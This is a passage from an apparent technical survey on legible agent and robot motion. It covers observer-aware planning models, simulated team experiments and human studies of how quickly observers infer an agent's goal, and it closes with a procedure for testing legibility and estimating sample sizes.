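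Legible leaders thus did more to help followers recognise items than to help teams finish sooner. On the foraging grids up to 8 × 8, followers recognised each item between half a step and one step sooner, or three to six steps over six items. But on the 5 × 5 and 8 × 8 grids, the team finished one step sooner on average, in 38 steps instead of 39 and in 54 instead of 55. On the three largest grids, followers recognised each item about 8 to 17 steps sooner, but the legible team was no more likely to finish first than on the small grids.

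### When a signal costs the team more than it returns

Earlier recognition saves time only if the follower would otherwise have arrived last. Suppose that a leader at the three roads is heading for A, that each unit of cost takes one step, and that the task ends when both teammates have arrived. If the leader takes the middle road, the follower learns the goal only when the leader arrives, after four steps. If the leader turns left, the follower learns it after one step, but the leader needs five steps to arrive. The team's total time depends on where the follower is:

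| Follower's position | Leader takes the middle road | Leader turns left |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting three steps from both goals | 7 | 5 |
| Waiting one step from both goals | 5 | 5 |
| Walking beside the leader | 4 | 5 |

PoLMDP's score does not depend on whether the follower needs the information, so a PoLMDP leader, unlike the corridor robot of Lo and colleagues, may signal even when signaling only delays the team.

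Signalling has another drawback in the pursuit task, because the prey move while the leader signals. On the 10 × 10 grid, the legible team caught all seven prey in about 90 steps, compared with 113 for the ordinary team. On the 15 × 15 grid, the follower still recognised the next prey sooner with a legible leader, but both teams needed about 135 steps. On the largest grid, both needed about 315. Faria and colleagues suggest that in a large space an ordinary leader's direct approach gives the prey less time to cluster, which offsets the benefit of a clear signal. They propose that the leader signal while the prey are spread out and switch to efficient behaviour when clusters begin to form.

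Legible teams were not significantly slower in any condition. But the simulated prey only ran away from the hunters and did not try to infer which prey the hunters would target next. An opponent that could read the leader's signals might benefit from them as much as the follower does.

### Computing with an active observer

Miura and Zilberstein point out that an OAMDP cannot represent transitions that depend on both agents' actions. In the most general case, the leader needs an interactive POMDP instead.

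A simpler model is enough if the leader knows how the follower forms beliefs and how it acts on each one. The follower's next move is then a known function of the state and the follower's belief, so the leader can plan with an ordinary MDP over both, as in belief tracking. But the state has to include both agents' positions. A 20 × 20 grid allows almost 160,000 pairs of positions, and a belief grid for six items at a resolution of 10 has 3,003 points, so the planner would have to store about 480 million values even for one fixed arrangement of items. In the pursuit task, two hunters and seven prey can occupy 400 cells in more than 10²³ ways.

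Faria and colleagues avoid most of this work by using neural networks and leaving out the follower's belief, so the leader cannot stop signalling once the follower has understood. In training, the follower apparently takes the optimal policy for the task from the start, so the leader never practises with one who hesitates or goes the wrong way.

### Several observers and other untested cases

Neither study shows whether people benefit. According to LORIA's announcement of the thesis defence, *Soutenance de thèse de Salome Lepers* (2025), Lepers tested predictability with human observers but only illustrated the model for partial views. The team study used programs as followers and compared PoLMDP only with a leader that ignored legibility. A comparison with a leader that announced the next target would be useful. It would also be useful to study teams without a fixed leader, in which each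 agent has something to tell the other, but Faria and colleagues leave these to future work.

An action can also be more legible to one observer than to another when they see different things. Suppose a second observer has a camera on the right road only. When an agent bound for A turns left, the first observer's belief in A rises to 0.88, but the second sees nothing and gives A a probability of 0.57. A builder who rewards the average belief would give the turn a reward of 0.72, while one who rewards the belief of the least informed observer would give it 0.57. The observers may also assume different values of β, so a signal strong enough for one is exaggerated for another.

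The planner would have to track a separate belief for each observer whose view or assumptions differ. With two goals and a resolution of 10, tracking one observer requires 11 grid points per state, two require 121, and five require 161,051. Persiani and Hellström mention 2020 work by Kulkarni and colleagues on planning for cooperative and adversarial observers at the same time, but in classical planning. Neither the PO-OAMDP experiments nor the team study includes more than one observer, or a teammate who sees only part of what the leader does.

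## Testing whether observers infer the goal

The followers in the team experiments were programs that reasoned as the leader's designers expected. People may reason differently, so the builder also has to measure what people infer from the agent's actions and how soon they infer it.

### What to measure

The most informative measure is the share of observers who name the true goal after each step. Persiani and Hellström call the simulated version of this measure n-legibility, where n is the number of steps seen so far. They let some steps count more than others when averaging.

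The weights can decide which policy wins. Suppose that people watch two policies and guess correctly this often:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 60% | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Second policy | 30% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

With equal weights, both policies average 70%. With weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the first policy scores 64% and the second 57%. With the weights reversed, the first scores 76% and the second 83%. The builder should therefore choose the weights before the test, based on when the observer has to act.

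How long people take to guess the goal depends on their caution as well as on the agent's behaviour, and the tester needs a rule for handling wrong guesses. Confidence is worth recording, but only alongside accuracy, because a misleading movement can make people confident of the wrong goal. The results should also include the extra steps the agent took or the reward it lost, since an agent can often make its goal a little clearer by taking a longer detour.

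Before recruiting participants, the builder can test the policy on simulated observers that were not used to plan it, because the transparent planner lost its advantage when the observer relied on landmarks. Baker and colleagues tested a rule of thumb that uses only the latest movement. It is a good second observer because it is simple and fitted people's judgements well.

### PoLMDP with human observers

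In *Guess what I'm doing*, Faria, Melo and Paiva recruited 150 people online. Each person watched ten videos of an agent with six possible goals and guessed which one it was heading for. Some people saw only the legible policy and others only the optimal one, so nobody could compare the two:

| | Optimal policy | Legible policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses | About 70% | About 85% |
| Average time | 18.22 s | 15.67 s |
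| Confidence, out of 7 | 5.78 | 6.08 |

Observers guessed the goal wrong half as often with the legible policy as with the optimal policy. The optimal policy was already fairly clear, given that random guessing would have been right 17% of the time.

The difference in time is harder to interpret because a wrong guess counted as the full length of the video. More wrong guesses would therefore raise a group's average time even if its correct guesses were just as fast. If every video lasted 30 seconds, correct guesses would have averaged 13.1 seconds with the legible policy and 13.2 with the optimal one, so nearly all of the difference would come from accuracy. If the videos lasted 25 seconds, the averages would be 14.0 and 15.3 seconds, and the legible policy would also have made people a little faster.

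Leaving out the wrong guesses can also skew the comparison, because the extra correct guesses in the legible group probably came from harder videos, which take longer. A better comparison is the share of all participants who have guessed correctly after 5 seconds, 10 seconds and so on.

People who saw the optimal policy were wrong twice as often as the other group, but their confidence was only 0.3 points lower.

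### Legible examples for a program

Faria, Melo and Paiva also gave examples of the legible and optimal policies to an inverse reinforcement learning program, which had to infer the agent's goal. They used four 10 × 10 mazes with six goals. When the examples were unconnected actions from different places, the program needed five legible examples or seven optimal ones to reach about 80% accuracy. When the examples formed a connected sequence, as an onlooker would see them, the difference was not significant.

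PoLMDP's scoring suits unconnected examples because it makes each action as clear as possible on its own. Neighbouring steps of one route often repeat the same evidence. If an agent walks five steps down a corridor that leads to three of the six goals, the first step rules out the other three and the next four may add nothing, but five actions from different parts of the maze can each rule out a different goal.

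But the people in the online study also watched connected movements, and the legible policy did help them. One possible reason for the difference is that the program could already detect small differences in cost that people overlook, so a clearer policy would help it less. An IRL program may therefore not be a good substitute for human participants.

There is little evidence from human observers about L-MDP beyond the initial findings in *Maximizing Legibility in Stochastic Environments*. Researchers do not seem to have shown L-MDP and PoLMDP policies to the same people, so nobody knows whether belief tracking makes an agent clearer to a human observer.

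### Robot waiters and restaurant guests

In *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation* (2022), Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni adapted Dragan and Srinivasa's formula for restaurant guests, who see only part of the room. They weighted each point on a robot's path by how close it was to the centre of a guest's field of view, which they set at 120 degrees. They then made first-person videos from five seats at one of two tables, showing a robot waiter heading for either table.

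Each of 300 people watched 60 videos and moved a slider to show which table they thought the robot was approaching. Each video played only while they held the slider, so the slider recorded their opinion at every moment. Taylor and colleagues derived three measures from these recordings. Clarity is the average confidence in the correct table. The envelope of readiness is the final part of the path during which the slider stays on the correct side. A moment of confusion is when the slider returns to within 5% of the middle, which counts as unsure.

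The baseline was an ordinary legible path for an observer who sees everything. The study therefore measures the benefit of allowing for a guest's view, and doesn't compare legible paths with efficient ones. These are the results when the robot approached the guest's own table:

| Seat | Ordinary path in view | Personalised path in view | Longer envelope of readiness | Moments of confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
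| A | 25% | 43% | Yes | Up from 0.34 to 0.59 |
| B | 29% | 50% | Yes | Up from 0.38 to 0.81 |
| C | 32% | 59% | Yes | No significant change |
| D | 41% | 100% | No | No significant change |
| E | 100% | 100% | No | Up from 0.18 to 0.31 |

Personalised paths helped guests with a poor view. Surprisingly, guests at seat D understood the robot no better, even though it was in view for the whole of their personalised path. A path made for one seat was also often less clear from the others, which matters for any robot with several observers.

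A test that recorded only one guess per video would have missed the increase in confusion. From seat A, much of the confusion came just after a sharp turn, although the formula gave the right table a high probability throughout. The participants' comments suggest why. When explaining how they recognised the robot's destination, 158 mentioned its direction of movement and 92 its eyes or where it was looking, but only 63 its distance from the tables. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest an observer model based on the robot's heading instead of the efficiency of its path. When asked to imagine being the waiter, 88 people said they would make their path clear by walking straight to the table, the opposite of an exaggerated detour.

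Taylor (2024), in *Goal-Expressive Movement for Social Navigation*, analysed the same data further and found that later moments on a path affected observers' understanding more than earlier ones, even when the path was unambiguous. Most legibility formulas, by contrast, give the early steps more weight.

Taylor then tested early and late signals on 32 people, using a real Fetch robot that moved between six goals. On some routes, the robot first had to cross an area where it could hardly show its goal. On these routes, people stayed confident of the goal for longer when the path signalled it later than when the path signalled it as early as possible, whether or not they had a distracting second task. Both kinds of path were again meant to be legible, so the result can guide when to signal but does not show how much signalling helps overall.

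### Passing a robot in a hallway

A pedestrian has to decide where to walk while working out what a robot will do. In *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026) asked 45 people to walk back and forth along a hallway two metres wide while a wheeled robot came the other way. Each person met five versions of the robot, all using the same planning framework.

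Of the five versions, one ignored legibility and another tried to make clear which end of the hallway it was heading for. The other three signalled which side they would pass on. One of these kept to a random side, another chose the side that the person seemed less likely to take, and the third, social momentum, reinforced whichever passing side was emerging from its own movements and the person's.

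To see how early each encounter was settled, Goyal and colleagues predicted at every moment how close the two would come if neither changed speed or direction. They then measured how long before the closest point this predicted gap rose above 0.8 metres for good:

| Version | Settled before passing | Robot's share of avoidance | Competence, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No legibility | 0.28 s | 14% | 5.05 |
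| Destination | 0.08 s | 9% | 4.62 |
| Random side | 1.22 s | 18% | 5.05 |
| Adaptive side | 1.16 s | 19% | 5.66 |
| Social momentum | 1.63 s | 23% | 5.75 |

The three versions that signalled a passing side settled the encounter significantly earlier than the other two. The version that signalled its destination did no better than the one without legibility, although it followed the usual definition of legible motion. The most efficient way for the robot to show that it was going to the end of the hallway was to drive straight towards it, which meant driving straight at the participant. Some participants said that this robot ignored where they were. In OAMDP terms, the types should have been passing sides rather than destinations, because pedestrians needed to know which side the robot would take.

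A questionnaire alone would have missed much of this. Goyal and colleagues asked people whether they could quickly and accurately tell where the robot was going, and the answers did not differ significantly between versions. The robot always went to the opposite end of the hallway, so the question may not have measured the uncertainty that mattered.

A swerve by the robot widens the predicted gap in the behavioural measure even if the person has understood nothing. The person did at least 77% of the avoiding in every version, so the robot's swerves are unlikely to explain the whole difference. But the measure can't distinguish a person who inferred the robot's goal from one who was just being polite. Goyal and colleagues also tuned each version separately, which may have favoured some of them.

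The random-side version helps rule out another explanation, that the robots did well because they kept to the side on which people usually pass. Only 51% of its encounters ended on the conventional side, compared with 76% for the version without legibility, yet it settled them almost a second earlier. However, people did not rate it as more competent, and some complained that it didn't adapt to how they walked.

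Another 45 people walked the same hallway while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone. Their ratings of the robots did not differ significantly, but their movements did. They and the robot settled the encounter 0.81 seconds before passing without legibility, 1.78 seconds before with an adaptive side, and 2.35 seconds before with social momentum. In the study's formula, a lower β represents an inattentive pedestrian and would call for stronger signals. Goyal and colleagues leave tests of other values of β to future work.

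### Why the gains differ so much

The size of a gain depends heavily on how ambiguous the baseline is. In the simulation in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, accuracy rose from 54% to 96%, but there were only two possible goals, so the baseline was hardly better than guessing. The gain in the maze videos was 15 percentage points, but the optimal policy already led to 70% correct answers with six goals, so there was less ambiguity to remove. Almost any legible policy could look impressive if it were tested only where the optimal policy reveals nothing about the goal.

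Gains can also shrink on real hardware. People's control effort fell by 47% in that simulation, but by only 27% with the physical arm. The participants and object positions also differed, so the hardware may not be the only reason. People using the arm handed over control earlier when its movement was legible, which a video study could not have measured because viewers have no control to hand over.

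Viewers of a maze video also see every move, know the list of possible goals, and lose little by guessing wrong. They can't get in the agent's way, and the agent can't react to them. Their answers therefore don't show whether recognising the goal sooner saves time. It saved only a little for most of the simulated teams. A correct guess also doesn't mean that the observer is comfortable with the agent, so studies need to ask about trust separately, as Rani and colleagues did.

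*Through the Clutter* compares two legible motion planners for Baxter robots in cluttered and uncluttered scenes, with people present, and shows that clutter affects how well a planner performs. A policy that is legible in an empty maze may therefore be less legible in a cluttered kitchen.

### A test procedure

A builder with a finished policy could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the scenes and measures in advance. Draw starting states and goals at random from those the agent will face in use, and keep the runs in which actions fail.
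2. Run the legible and optimal policies with several simulated observers. These should include different values of β, an observer who uses only the latest movement, and one who considers an extra goal. If the legible policy helps only the observer it was planned for, revise it before involving people.
3. Show recordings to people who have never seen the agent, with each person seeing only one policy. Stop each recording at a random point and ask the person to divide 100 points among the goals and "somewhere else". This gives accuracy and confidence in one answer, without the problem of how to time a wrong guess.
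4. Report the share of correct answers at each point, together with the extra task cost. Compare the first few recordings with the last few to see whether people are learning the agent's habits.
5. Let a smaller group work beside the real agent on a task in which their best action depends on its goal. Measure when they act and how long the joint task takes, and distract half of them.

If the agent can speak or display text, a third policy that takes the optimal route and announces the goal is worth including in the test, because a detour is hard to justify if it does no better than an announcement.

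The number of participants needed depends on the smallest gain worth detecting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 85% correct at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs about 120 independent answers per policy. If each person gives ten answers and the correlation between them is 0.2, those ten provide about as much information as 3.6 independent answers, so the test needs about 34 people per policy. Detecting a rise from 80% to 85% would take about 900 independent answers per policy, or about 250 people giving ten answers each.
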